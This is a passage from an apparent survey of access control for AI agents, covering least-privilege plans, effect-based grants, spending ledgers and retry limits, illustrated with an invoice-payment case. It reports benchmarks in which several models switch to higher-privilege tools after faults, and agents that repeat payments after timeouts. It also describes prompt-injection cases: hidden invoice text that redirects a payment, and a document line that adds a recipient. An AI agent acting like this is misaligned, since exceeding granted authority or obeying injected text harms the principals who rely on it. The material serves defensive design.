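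*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) takes the opposite approach and trains a model to write narrower grants for the helper agents it recruits. In one case, a main agent had to judge whether a reported boundary change was justified, and divided the work between helpers for satellite images, survey data and legal documents. The trained model gave each helper only the tools and files for its own part, and the task still succeeded. But the main agent set the grants, so an attacker who controlled it could have widened them.

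### Choosing the plan

Least privilege has to apply to the choice of plan, before anyone calculates permissions. The assistant could prepare its report locally or through a hosted service, and MiniScope would find the smallest set of scopes for either plan. If the assistant proposed the hosted service, the user would see a minimal request and have no reason to suspect that the report could be prepared without disclosing data to the service.

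Let A(p) be the authority that plan p requires. For the report, the two plans need:

- A(local) = {read the records, send the report to its recipient}
- A(hosted) = {read the records, disclose them to the service, send the report to its recipient}

The first set is a proper subset of the second, so the local plan needs less authority. Wei and Xiong conclude that least privilege should be applied to whole plans rather than individual calls. An authorisation system that checks one call at a time cannot do this, because it never compares the plans.

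Least privilege is a way to choose only between plans that would do the job properly, so someone has to set the standard. The hosted service might read scanned tables correctly where the local program makes mistakes, and a report full of errors does not meet the goal, even if producing it needs less authority. A company that already knows what it will not accept can say so before the agent plans. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Prudentia that gives the planner the policies and labels on the data, partly to avoid unnecessary requests for approval. Given a rule that supplier records must stay inside the company, the accounts agent would not propose uploading an invoice to an online text-recognition service.

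### Measuring excess

A simple way to measure excess is the over-grant index, the share of granted permissions that the task does not need. If G is the set of granted permissions and N the set of needed ones, the index is

|G − N| / |G|

If an agent receives 12 permissions and needs 3 of them, the index is 9/12, or 0.75. An index of 0 means every granted permission is needed. If the 32 methods under the narrowest scopes count as needed, ChatGPT's old Gmail connector had an index of 18/50, or 0.36.

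The index measures what an agent could do, while *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures what agents choose to do when they have more authority than they need. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, contains 544 scenarios in eight fields, such as databases, healthcare and education. In each scenario, the agent has six tools that can complete the task, three of which carry more privilege than the others. For instance, to answer a question about a calendar, an agent could use a tool that reads only the calendar or one that can search the whole workspace, including email and files.

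When the agent tried a lower-privilege tool, the simulation returned a temporary fault such as a connection error. The agent could then retry, switch to another lower-privilege tool or move to a higher-privilege one. Yang and colleagues counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool within five turns while a lower-privilege one remained untried.

Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9 per cent, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent. The faults had a large effect. GPT-5.2 began with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to a powerful tool in 13 scenarios after trying one modest tool and in 35 after trying two. A connection error is no reason to think that more privilege would help. Once faults occurred, prompting models to use the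 least privilege helped only slightly, and further training worked better. *FORTIS* (2026), a similar benchmark, identifies another cause. If a modest tool lacks an optional feature, a model may treat the gap as permission to use a more powerful tool that has it.

ToolPrivBench needs a clear ranking of privilege, so reviewers discarded scenarios in which the difference was ambiguous. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) shows that real services often have no such ranking. Xu generated tasks from the published permission tables for Microsoft Graph, which gives access to Microsoft 365, and for Google's services, then computed every minimal grant for each task. A grant is minimal if it is sufficient for the task and contains no smaller grant that is also sufficient. About 30 per cent of the Microsoft tasks and 3 per cent of the Google tasks had more than one minimal grant,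 none of which contained another. The tasks came from the structure of the tables, so the rates for real agents may differ.

To read the details of a project in Google's database service BigQuery, an agent can hold either a scope that allows 286 methods in 10 services, including methods that change data, or a read-only scope that allows 565 methods in 27 services. A company worried about damage would prefer the read-only scope, and one worried about leaks would prefer the other. Microsoft's privilege levels often do not help a company choose between permissions. For example, two permissions that suffice for the same task are both at level 4, although one reaches 355 endpoints (addresses that accept requests) and the other reaches 11.

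Xu also had six frontier models choose from lists of minimal and larger grants. They picked a minimal grant in 99 per cent of 1,708 decisions, which suggests that leading models now avoid plainly excessive grants when they are given the options side by side. But in 22 per cent of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk: the number of operations, the number that change data, the number of services and the amount of administrative power. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

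The over-grant index has the same weakness in a cruder form, because it counts every permission equally. An agent with three needless permissions to read public calendars scores worse than one with a single needless permission to make payments, if each also has three permissions it needs. The score depends too on how finely the service divides its permissions. An agent that only needs to read records but holds one "manage records" permission scores 0 if the service offers nothing narrower. The index ignores how long a grant lasts and which values a call may contain. It gives the hosted plan for the report a perfect score if N is what that plan needs.

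An agent with a low index may still be unable to do its job. If it needs three permissions and receives only one of them, its index is 0 but the task fails. A company should therefore also record how often agents lack a permission they need, which was the more common error in ASTRA's three-tool tasks.

### Payroll and the corrected invoice

The methods differ most in the unrelated access they allow and the legitimate work they block. In the table, the Mission has the permissions listed earlier, and the finance manager has approved MiniScope's request for the agent's original plan.

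| Method | Payroll request | Corrected total of 4,830 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Mission with a limit of 4,800 euros | fails | payment fails |
| MiniScope | fails if payroll has its own scope | payment passes |
| Language model matches tools to the task | fails if payroll has its own tool and the model judges correctly | payment passes |

A task-bound grant blocks the payroll request even when the agent acts for a manager who can open payroll herself, because she approved access to only one supplier's record. Purpose labels also blocked the request, but they would have let the agent read all the other suppliers' records.

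MiniScope and the matcher allow the corrected payment only because, like roles, they do not check amounts. The Mission blocks it, and the server cannot raise the limit without a new approval. McGuinness recommends general limits, such as a ceiling on the amount, for tasks whose details are unknown in advance. But a higher ceiling leaves room for overpayment, as would a range of amounts in Progent's rule. For a single invoice, the tight limit is probably worth the interruption of a second approval. The new request can include the reason the total changed, which Alice's picnic request could not do. The agent writes that explanation, so the manager should check it against the supplier's corrected invoice.

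## Effects: authority by what an action changes

Progent's rule fixed the supplier's account number, and the Mission capped the payment at 4,800 euros. Both limits concern what happens to the company's money, but someone has to attach each one to a particular tool or service. An effect-based rule applies the limit to the result, whichever tool produces it.

An effect is what an action reads, changes, spends or discloses, including to whom and how much. Before a call runs, the enforcement point determines which effects it could have and refuses the call unless the principal has allowed all of them.

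### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

Clark and Wilson's *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) judged operations by their results. It argued that military systems mainly protected secrets, while businesses worried more about fraud and error in their records. Bookkeepers already had a defence in double-entry accounting, which records every payment once as a reduction in cash and once in a matching account. If a clerk alters only one of the two entries, the books no longer balance.

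In the Clark–Wilson model, users can change important data only by running a transformation procedure, which is a program that someone has certified to turn valid data into valid data. A second kind of program, the integrity verification procedure, checks whether the data is valid at a given moment. If the data starts out valid and every certified procedure keeps it valid, then by induction it is still valid after any number of changes.

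Each permission links a user, a procedure and the data items the procedure may change for that user. A clerk may therefore run "record payment" on the ledger without being able to open the ledger in an editor. The person who certifies a procedure may not run it. Data from outside, such as a supplier's invoice, counts as unverified, and a procedure that accepts it must either convert it into valid data or reject it.

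The paper soon led to a three-day workshop in October 1987, sponsored by two professional societies and two US government bodies, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

Valid data can still record an unauthorised payment. If the accounts agent pays 4,800 euros to an attacker and enters the payment in both places, the books balance. A company can certify a stricter procedure that compares the payee with the purchase order, but it can't write a new procedure for every task it gives an agent, so it also needs a way to state which valid changes each task may make.

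### The AGAC grant and the effect contract

AGAC (short for Agentic Access Control) is the formal model that Wei and Xiong propose for this. It defines an effect as

e = (action, resource, recipients, amount)

where the action might be to read, write, disclose or spend, and the last two parts apply only to some effects. A grant names its issuer, the agent that receives it and the task, and it has a version number. Four other parts set the limits:

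- C, the set of allowed effects
- O, the obligations, which are facts that must hold before an effect goes ahead
- X, the context rules, which determine who or what may settle details the grant leaves open
- Δ, the validity conditions, such as an expiry time

For the invoice, the finance manager might issue a grant with this set of effects:

```
C = { (read, invoice archive),
      (read, record of supplier S-117),
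      (spend, payments account, to A-2093, at most 4,800 EUR),
      (disclose, receipt, to the named colleague) }
```

Each line covers every effect that matches it, so the third covers a payment of 12 euros as well as one of 4,800 euros. O could require that someone has approved the invoice, X could let the staff directory supply the colleague's email address, and Δ could end the grant at midnight.

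The system then needs to know what each call could do. A call c consists of an operation, its arguments and the service that carries it out. Its effect contract, κ(c), is a certified list of the effects the call could have, including effects on third parties. The contract may list effects that don't occur, but it must not omit any that do:

actual effects of c ⊆ κ(c)

This makes the contract an over-approximation. The contract for a search includes reading the invoice archive, for example, even if the search finds nothing.

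A call passes only if κ(c) ⊆ C, meaning that the grant includes every effect in the call's contract. The obligations must also hold, and AGAC separately checks money already spent and restrictions attached to data. The system refuses any call without a contract.

| Call | Effects in its contract | Inside C? |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the invoice | read the invoice archive | yes |
| Open the supplier's record | read the record of S-117 | yes |
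| Pay 4,800 euros to A-2093 | spend 4,800 euros, to A-2093 | yes |
| Email the receipt | disclose the receipt, to the colleague | yes |
| Change the supplier's account number | write the record of S-117 | no |

AGAC applies the containment test twice. When the agent proposes or revises a plan, the system combines the contracts of all the planned calls into one set and checks whether that set lies inside C. It then tests each call again just before the call runs. The two tests are mathematically equivalent, because a combined set lies inside C exactly when each of its parts does. The second test is still useful because the agent may depart from its plan, or a tool may change after the plan is checked. The work per call depends on the length of the grant and the contract, not on how much text the language model has read.

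AGAC can accommodate older models. For example, if an administrator derives C from the agent's role, AGAC can work much like role-based access control.

### The soundness proof

Wei and Xiong prove that nothing outside the grant can happen if two conditions hold. Every contract must be complete, and every effect must come from a call that an enforcement point has tested. The proof takes three lines:

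1. Let e be any effect that occurs. It came from some call c, and the contract for c is complete, so e ∈ κ(c).
2. The enforcement point let c through, so κ(c) ⊆ C.
3. Therefore e ∈ C.

The proof does not depend on the agent's honesty, competence or plan. It does require every effect to be checked at an enforcement point, which is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation applied to effects. If the payments service also accepted instructions by an unchecked route, such as an uploaded batch file, the guarantee would fail for payments.

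The result also holds for helper agents, because an agent can pass on no more than its own grant. It may remove effects and add obligations or conditions, but not the reverse. A helper that only needs to find the invoice could receive just the right to read the archive. A compromised main agent could still give a helper everything it holds, but no chain of helpers can produce an effect outside the original C.

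Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, prove a similar result for agents that gain new tools and memories after a user has authorised them. In their model the user fixes an effect ceiling B when making the grant. The agent's active authority P can shrink freely and can grow again if certain evidence supports it, but it can never exceed B. For any call that the system admits,

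actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ P ⊆ B

Showing that an agent stayed within its grant does not show that it served the user's intentions, or that data cannot leak through a combination of permitted effects. For example, an agent authorised to pay a supplier could pay one euro and stop without exceeding its grant.

### What injected text can still choose

Suppose an invoice contains hidden instructions to pay account B-6012, and the agent obeys. The contract for the new call then contains a payment to B-6012, which is not in C, so the enforcement point refuses the call. The attacker would have to change the grant or the contract to get the call accepted. Both reach the enforcement point as signed objects, separately from the documents and messages that the model reads, and invoice text worded as a new grant has no valid signature. This protects every value in the grant, just as Mellafe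 Zuvic's list of verified accounts protected the payout account.

Injected text can still influence which of the allowed effects occur. In Wei and Xiong's example, an agent must send a summary to Alice, and a document it reads contains the words "also copy finance-bob". If the grant allows disclosure only to Alice, the system refuses to send the summary to Bob. But if the user approved both recipients in advance and left the choice open, the injected text can cause the agent to send it to Bob.

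In AGAC, such choices are meant to depend on sources, such as a staff directory, that are named in the context rules X. But its central test has no separate condition for X, so an implementation would have to enforce those rules by tracking where each value came from.

The invoice grant leaves one such choice open, because it allows any payment up to 4,800 euros. Hidden text could cause the agent to underpay the supplier by sending only 1,200 euros. The manager can prevent this by fixing the exact amount. Even when a grant fixes every detail, injected text may make the agent stop early, change the order of its calls or attempt the same call repeatedly.

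### Three classes of reversibility

A grant may allow effects that differ greatly in how much harm a mistake would do. AGAC classifies effects as reversible or irreversible, and requires more approval for irreversible ones.

| Class | Examples in the accounts department | Approval required |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | searching for an invoice | standing authority is enough |
| Compensable writes, which someone can reverse at some cost | changing a supplier's telephone number | standing authority is enough |
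| Irreversible effects | sending an email, making a payment that nobody can recall | fresh human approval and separation of duty |

Standing authority is permission an agent holds in advance for a kind of work. A finance manager could let an agent search an archive all year, but each payment would need its own approval from someone other than the person who requested it. Physical actions count as irreversible, as payments do, because a robot that has opened a valve cannot recover what flowed through it.

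Many of the actions that make an agent useful are classed as irreversible. Every email is a disclosure, so a strict reading of the rule requires someone to approve each receipt the agent sends. A department that applied the rule this strictly would probably accumulate routine approval requests that nobody read properly.

Compensable writes, the middle class, can also cause harm that restoring the data does not undo. Anyone can restore an overwritten bank account number in a minute, so the change counts as compensable and standing authority could cover it. But if a payment goes out before then, restoring the number does not bring the money back. A company should therefore classify a write by what relies on the data as well as by how easily someone can change it back.

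Some payments can be recovered. Zhou and Zhang give a refund as an example of a compensating action and point out that no such action can undo an unauthorised disclosure.

### The argument for stating authority in effects

The case for this approach has four steps:

1. Principals care about the consequences of what an agent does.
2. Tool names and operation types do not determine those consequences.
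3. A system can list a call's possible consequences before the call runs.
4. Principals should therefore state an agent's authority as a set of effects.

The finance manager cares where the 4,800 euros go, and probably doesn't care whether the agent used a payment tool or filled in a web form. But people also care why an action is taken. Most participants in Tschantz and colleagues' survey judged the same disclosure by the case worker's goal, whereas an effect-based rule would treat the disclosure the same way whatever the goal.

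A company that has made promises about the purposes for which it uses data still needs purpose rules, even if it authorises agents by effect. A supporter of effects can reply that misused data usually leads to some further effect, such as an unwanted advertisement, which the grant can exclude. But the exclusion works only if that effect also passes an enforcement point, and it often won't once the data has reached another organisation.

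There is also evidence that people who think about the consequences of actions may not set firm limits on them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, a second relied on automatic review by a model, and a third wrote rules in advance. The rules assigned "allow", "ask" or "never" to each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

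The group that wrote rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, 20.1 percentage points less than the group asked to approve every action and 14.5 points less than the group with automatic review. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later. When asked, they approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people did not reliably spend less time overall once Yan included the time spent writing the rules.

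AGAC's supporters can fairly reply that "spend money" is much vaguer than "spend at most 4,800 euros, to A-2093", and that approving one payment for one task is easier than choosing between "allow" and "never" for all spending. But the participants approved many actions they had not requested, even though they saw a description of each one when the system asked them, so more precise categories might not have changed the result.

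The claim that names and verbs do not determine consequences has better support. Yan compared several ways to label tools by consequence. Matching keywords, such as verbs, in the tools' descriptions and grouping tools into broad, OAuth-style scopes each agreed with human labels less often than a language model did.

Good design can make a tool's name determine its consequence, as when a tool does nothing except pay approved invoices to verified accounts. But the name is reliable only because someone checked the program behind it and so established what AGAC calls an effect contract. They would have to check again after every update, and they could not check a tool that another company runs.

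### Contracts for other people's services

The weakest step is the claim that a system can list a call's possible consequences in advance. A contract that lists every conceivable effect is always complete, but it would make the system refuse every call. AGAC needs contracts that are complete yet narrow enough to allow useful calls, and a company that cannot inspect a service's code will struggle to write one.

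Listing all of an action's effects is difficult because much of what a service does is invisible from outside. Zhou and Zhang note that a call may open additional resources, forward data to another service or schedule an action for later. Even a read can reveal more than it appears to. In an example from Sharma and Grossman, an agent is allowed to read this week's calendar but not next week's. If an event this week is labelled "weekly", the agent also learns about an event next week. Sharma and Grossman consider it debatable whether the application's list of required permissions is at fault.

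Someone also has to decide where a call's effects end. Suppose the company's email provider sends all attachments to a security firm for virus scanning. A complete contract for the email tool would then list disclosing the receipt to that firm as an effect. The manager's grant does not cover that disclosure, so the system would refuse to send an ordinary email. Leaving the scanning out of the contract would avoid this, but the contract would then be incomplete.

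Loose contracts block useful work in the same way. If a bank charges up to 15 euros for some transfers and cannot tell in advance which ones, the contract for every transfer must include the possible fee. The invoice grant allows only a payment to the supplier, so the system would refuse the transfer. The manager could add the fee to the grant, but she would first have to know about it. A service that can't produce contracts for individual calls causes a bigger problem. Its contract for any payment might be "spend any amount, to anyone", which no sensible grant would allow.

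A service's effects can also change. A tool that starts forwarding its input to an outside company has a new effect, even if its name and arguments stay the same. The old contract doesn't list that effect, so the enforcement point will let the call through.

Wei and Xiong propose a registry to deal with this. Only a service's operator, or an auditor the operator has authorised, may sign the service's contracts. Each contract names one version of the service, so a contract for version 3 cannot authorise a call to version 4. The registry can revoke a contract that proves wrong. A public log that nobody can edit would expose an operator who gave different contracts to different customers. The enforcement point refuses any call whose contract is missing or out of date.

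These measures make it clear who is responsible for a contract, but they cannot ensure that the contract is accurate. A signature shows that the operator wrote the contract, but a careless or dishonest operator could sign an inaccurate one. The version check relies on the version number that the service reports, so a service that changed its behaviour without changing its number would pass. Wei and Xiong acknowledge that the proof requires complete contracts and that they cannot guarantee completeness for outside services. If someone steals a signing key, the guarantee fails for that service until the registry revokes the key.

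A company can gather its own evidence about a service. Zhou and Zhang suggest combining the developer's description with program analysis where the code is available, trial runs in an isolated environment, and monitoring of where data goes. Comparing results across versions of the service could reveal a new recipient of the data. But a trial run shows only what happened during the trial, so it could easily miss a service that forwards data once a month or only for large payments.

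Yan had a language model label each tool's actions from its name, description and input format. On 100 previously unseen tools, the model chose exactly the same set of actions as human reviewers for 69 per cent, and the same main action for 90 per cent. The sample deliberately included difficult tools, so agreement might be higher on a typical collection. The reviewers worked from the same descriptions and never ran the tools, so a model could agree with them every time and still miss an effect that the supplier had left out.

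Zhang and Zhang add a sensible precaution by listing in the grant the kinds of change after which it remains valid, such as a new memory or a new tool. After any other change, the system suspends the grant before the agent's next action, even if the effects the agent requests are still within the ceiling. If the payments service moved to a new version halfway through the task, the agent would have to wait for the manager. The precaution protects the company only from changes that the monitoring software can detect.

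Signed contracts are far from current practice. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 working MCP servers on the public internet, which found that about 41 per cent offered their tools without any authentication. Operators who do not check who is calling are unlikely to publish certified lists of effects.

AGAC is a specification. Wei and Xiong provide file formats for grants and contracts and describe six test tasks, including the message meant to add Bob, but they report no measurements of the model in operation. It is unknown how many attacks it would stop, how much legitimate work it would block and how much overhead it would add. They concede that people will ignore it if the overhead is too high.

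A company could therefore accept that effects are what matter and still control most tools in simpler ways. But it doesn't have to write contracts for everything. Read-only permissions and roles may be enough for searching the archive, while payments and disclosures justify the effort of a full contract.

### VeriSafe Agent: checking a tap before it takes effect

At least one working system decides whether to allow an action by predicting what it will change. *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification* (Lee, Im and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriSafe Agent, which supervises agents that operate phone apps by tapping and typing. It checks each action beforehand because a later check would come too late to stop a payment or a message.

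App developers first declare the states that matter, such as the name of the restaurant a user is about to book, and add code that reports how a tap would change them. This takes about five to ten lines per state. When the user gives an instruction, a language model translates it into logical rules. For "Reserve restaurant R before 7 PM", the main rule is roughly:

restaurant = R and date = today and time < 19:00 and available = true → reserve

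When the agent tries to tap a button, VeriSafe intercepts the tap, obtains the expected change and compares it with the rules. The comparison follows fixed logic, so VeriSafe needs the language model to write the rules but not to check each tap.

Many taps are intermediate steps. An agent that has to buy three apples may add them to the basket one at a time, so the quantity is wrong until it adds the last one. VeriSafe therefore only warns the agent about an ordinary mismatch, and lets the tap through if the agent repeats it. It blocks a critical action, such as making a reservation, unless every condition holds.

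Lee and colleagues tested VeriSafe on 300 instructions for 18 apps. The recorded actions matched the instruction in 150 cases, and the researchers had altered the instruction in the other 150 so that the actions were wrong. VeriSafe classified 94.3 per cent correctly when it wrote its rules from scratch, and 98.33 per cent when it had a stored list of the states relevant to each instruction. With the list, it wrongly rejected four of the correct sequences (2.7 per cent) and missed one of the wrong ones (0.7 per cent).

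On the 25 most complex instructions, a method in which GPT-4o reviewed each action before it ran raised false alarms on 60 per cent of the correct sequences. The agent completed 10 of these 25 tasks without help. VeriSafe's feedback enabled it to complete 9 of the 15 it had failed, or 13 with the stored list. Feedback from the language-model reviewers did not enable it to complete any of them.

These results show that a system can predict effects accurately when someone has described the app well. Lee and colleagues had no access to the commercial apps' code, so they annotated the screens by hand, which is the same work that AGAC's contracts would require. The study also tested mistakes and not attacks, and VeriSafe has several weaknesses that an attacker could exploit:

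- The agent itself marks which actions are critical. If an injected instruction led it to leave a payment unmarked, VeriSafe would give only a warning, which the agent could override by repeating the tap.
- The rules cover only the states that the user's instruction involves. An action that changed something else would not break any of them.
- VeriSafe accepts text that is similar in meaning to the expected value, so that "Jan 01" matches "January 1st". A payment system would need an exact match, because fraudsters often choose names that resemble a real supplier's.

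A bank or accounts department could fix the first problem by making its own list of critical actions. The second requires a rule like AGAC's, which denies everything the grant does not include.

### The wrong payee and the corrected invoice

For the accounts agent, the results depend on how precisely the grant and the contracts describe a payment.

| Grant and contract | Wrong payee | Corrected total of 4,830 euros |
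|---|---|---|
| Both specify the account and the amount | update and payment both fail | payment fails |
| Grant specifies both, but the contract is "spend any amount, to anyone" | update and payment both fail, as would the legitimate payment | payment fails |
| Both specify the supplier's name and the amount, and the service looks up the account | update fails, but payment passes if someone else has changed the record | payment fails |

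The precise version protects against paying the wrong payee better than a role or a CRUD matrix alone, because it blocks both the change to the supplier's record and a direct payment to the attacker's account. It would also block the payment if the agent found a second tool that could send money, since the limit applies to the effect. As with Progent's rule, the account number in the grant must come from a verified record.

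AGAC calculates a contract from the call alone, which is a problem when the service looks up the account itself. This call contains only the supplier's name, and a contract covering every account the record might contain would exceed a grant for A-2093, so the system would refuse the payment. Zhang and Zhang define effects by the current state as well as the action, and VeriSafe reads the app's state before each tap. For payments, the simplest solution is for the enforcement point to look up the account and include its number in the call.

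The corrected invoice fails in every row because 4,830 euros is more than the grant allows. The refusal can at least include the limit that the payment exceeded. The manager could avoid issuing a new grant for each correction by allowing up to 5,000 euros and adding an obligation that the amount must match the total in the company's register of approved invoices. Under AGAC, an obligation is met only when the named approver has signed a record of it. Once a colleague has checked the supplier's correction and signed the new total, the payment of 4,830 euros can go ahead under the existing grant. If a fraudster had only edited the invoice, the payment would still exceed the registered total by 30 euros.

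## Limits, repeated attempts and withdrawn grants

Roles, operation types, purpose labels and Progent's payment rule all let the accounts agent repeat a payment after a timeout, because they check each call on its own. To refuse the second call, the system needs a record of what has already happened, called the authorisation state.

### Rules that record facts

Becker's *Specification and Analysis of Dynamic Authorisation Policies* gives the example of a cheque that a manager may initiate only if nobody has initiated it already. The rule checks that no initiation has been recorded, so granting the first request must record one, or the next manager's request would pass too. Most policy languages could express the check but not the update, so programmers had to write the update into the enforcement point's code.

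Becker and Nanz (2007), in *A Logic for State-Modifying Authorization Policies*, put the update in the rule itself. A rule in their logic has conditions, followed by facts to add (+) or remove (−) if the conditions hold. For a company that requires two managers for each payment, the rules are roughly:

```
initiate(x, p)   if manager(x) and not initiated(p)
                 then +initiated(p), +initiatedBy(x, p)

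authorise(x, p)  if manager(x) and initiated(p)
                 and not initiatedBy(x, p)
                 then +authorised(p)
```

Here x is a person and p is a payment. Once Maria has initiated payment 42, nobody can initiate it again, and Maria cannot authorise it. These rules enforce the separation of duty that Ferraiolo and Kuhn wanted in 1992 and that roles alone could not guarantee.

Adding "authorised(42)" changes the authorisation state, while sending the money changes a bank balance. Becker and Nanz's logic covers only changes to the authorisation state. The second rule doesn't check whether someone has already authorised the payment. If two of Maria's colleagues each authorise it, both requests succeed, but the second leaves the authorisation state unchanged because the fact is already there. A payment program that sent money after every successful authorisation would still pay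 twice. Adding "and not authorised(p)" to the rule's conditions would prevent this.

Plain facts are also a poor way to keep count, so a spending limit needs a number that the system can update. In another of Becker and Nanz's examples, a customer who buys a film may play it twice, and the system records one fact for the purchase and one for each play. If the customer bought the film again after both plays, they would get no more, because all three facts would already be recorded.

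Rules that change the state are harder to check than fixed ones, because the result of a request depends on all the requests before it. Becker therefore offers two kinds of analysis. One searches for a sequence of requests that leads to a given state, such as one in which the same manager has both initiated and authorised a payment. The other tries to prove that no sequence can lead to that state, however many people take part.

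### Permission that changes with use

*The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) sets out usage control, which extends access control to what happens during and after access. It has two features that earlier models mostly lacked: using a resource can change the attributes on which later decisions depend, and the system can recheck permission while the use continues.

A prepaid account illustrates the first feature. For a subject s, an object o and a right r:

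allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ credit(s) ≥ price(o, r)

Before the use begins, the system sets credit(s) to credit(s) − price(o, r). A reader with 10 euros of credit who opens a 6-euro book has 4 euros left and cannot open another at the same price. The arrow means only that enough credit is necessary, so the system may still refuse the request under other rules.

Park and Sandhu illustrate the second feature with a resource that ten people may use at once. When an eleventh person arrives, the system lets them in and ends the session that started earliest. Rechecking would suit an agent that searches an archive all afternoon, because the search could stop as soon as someone withdrew permission. It helps much less with a payment, which may finish before the second check. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) extends the idea from a single resource to the agent's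 overall freedom to act, which would shrink or grow with the current evidence about it.

Park and Sandhu deliberately leave open how a system carries out the updates, but mention that it may need a lock. *Specifying a Usage Control System* later listed concurrency among the challenges of specifying a practical version. When several agents share a limit, the order of the updates determines whether the limit holds.

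### Two helpers and one budget

Wei and Xiong write that "two agents each permitted one purchase will buy two". If the accounts agent recruits two helpers and lets each spend up to 4,800 euros, they can spend 9,600 euros together, even though neither has more authority than the agent that recruited it.

Keeping a shared total does not solve the problem if the system checks the total and updates it in separate steps:

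1. The first helper asks to pay 4,800 euros. The total is 0, so the request passes.
2. The second helper asks to pay 4,800 euros. The total is still 0, so this request passes too.
3. The first helper pays, and the total rises to 4,800.
4. The second helper pays, and the total rises to 9,600.

Each check was correct when the system made it. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) calls the failure stale authorisation, because the system acts on a permission after the facts that justified it have changed.

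The remedy is to reserve the money before acting, and to check the limit and record the reservation in one indivisible step. Let B be the budget, R the amount reserved and C the amount committed, meaning actually spent. A ledger that all the helpers share allows three operations, each of them indivisible:

- Reserve a: if R + C + a ≤ B, add a to R. Otherwise refuse.
- Commit a: subtract a from R and add it to C.
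- Release a: subtract a from R, because the payment will not happen.

With a budget of 4,800 euros, the first helper's reservation raises R to 4,800. The second helper's request would bring the sum to 9,600, so the ledger rejects it, even though no money has moved yet.

Wei and Xiong prove that spending can never exceed the budget. The proof shows that R + C ≤ B at all times:

1. At the start R and C are both 0, so the inequality holds.
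2. A reservation goes ahead only if the inequality will still hold afterwards.
3. A commit moves an amount from R to C and leaves the sum unchanged.
4. A release reduces the sum.
5. The operations happen one after another, so no reservation can rely on an out-of-date total. The inequality therefore always holds, and since R is never negative, C ≤ B.

The number of helpers and the timing of their requests make no difference. But the proof assumes that every payment has a reservation, that the reservation covers the full cost (which an effect contract would have to certify) and that the ledger counts each payment once. If the enforcement point cannot reach the ledger, Wei and Xiong require it to refuse. If nobody knows whether a payment went through, they count the money as spent until someone finds out.

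Because the limit applies to one task, an attacker who can split a purchase into n tasks, each with budget B, can spend nB. Ten tasks with budgets of 4,800 euros allow 48,000 euros, while each task's ledger stays within its limit. Wei and Xiong's solution is to issue each grant against a running total for the principal. If the finance manager's total is capped at 10,000 euros, she can have two tasks of 4,800 euros open at once, but the system would refuse to create a third, which would bring the sum to 14,400. The same proof applies, with R and C summed over all her tasks.

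This design keeps all the records in the service that issues grants, so a fault there affects every task. Someone also has to decide whose spending to add up. If each manager has a separate total, an attacker who can start tasks through two managers can spend up to both limits. A company worried about that would also need a limit for the whole department.

### Retrying and replanning

The usual protection against a repeated request is an operation identifier, often called an idempotency key. The agent's software attaches an identifier to a payment and uses the same one when it retries. If the bank has already processed a payment with that identifier, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again. Ordinary programs handle timeouts this way, and it works because their code distinguishes a retry from a new request.

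An agent may instead replan after a timeout. It might look at the unpaid invoice, decide to pay it, and create what its software treats as a new payment, with a new identifier. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, measured how often this happens. They gave agents from three model families 282 high-risk actions and made the result of each action uncertain in one of four ways, across 10,152 runs. In 39.8 per cent of the runs, the agent proposed an equivalent action again.

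| What went wrong | Runs with an equivalent second request |
|---|---|
| The confirmation was lost | 58% |
| The request timed out | 46% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
| The work passed to another agent or restarted | 24% |

A system that issued single-use tokens rejected every used token but gave the agent a new one whenever the agent asked. The user had approved one payment, but the system limited only the use of each token and not the number of payments.

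Xu and colleagues built CapLease, which limits how many times an agent may perform an action under each user approval. It stores this limit in one record for each combination of action and approval. If the agent requests the same combination again, CapLease uses the existing record and grants no new authority. CapLease also generates the operation identifier from that record, so the bank receives the same identifier on every retry, even if the agent gives its request a different name. In the tests, an ordinary server that kept the same records gave the same protection, which suggests that companies need the stored record more than a new kind of token.

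CapLease has to recognise when two differently worded calls would do the same thing, such as when one gives the amount as "4800" and the other as "4,800.00". Xu and colleagues wrote rules for each tool that convert calls to a standard form, and tested them on 324 pairs of equivalent calls and 324 pairs with different effects. The rules reduced the share of equivalent calls that escaped detection from 13.9 to 0.9 per cent, and never matched two calls with different effects. Because the rules are specific to each tool, a payment repeated through a different tool would be harder to catch.

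A retry must also use the same approval. If a payment times out and the agent's software asks the finance manager to approve it again, and she does, CapLease has a new approval and allows a second payment. A warning that the first payment might already have gone through would help her decide. But separate approvals also let CapLease distinguish a duplicate from two genuine payments of the same amount to the same supplier.

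### What withdrawing a grant can stop

If the finance manager discovers that the invoice is fraudulent and withdraws the grant, the effects she can still prevent depend on how far the payment has progressed.

| Stage | What withdrawing the grant achieves |
|---|---|
| The agent has not reserved the money | The ledger refuses the reservation |
| The ledger has reserved the money, but no request has gone to the bank | The system can cancel the operation and release the money |
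| The bank has the request but has not replied | The system can ask the bank to cancel, perhaps too late |
| The bank has paid | The payment stands, and the company can only try to recover the money |
| The agent has emailed the receipt | The recipient keeps the information |

Wei and Xiong give each grant a version number. Withdrawing the grant raises the number, and the ledger rejects new reservations made under the old number. Operations already under way continue through the stages above.

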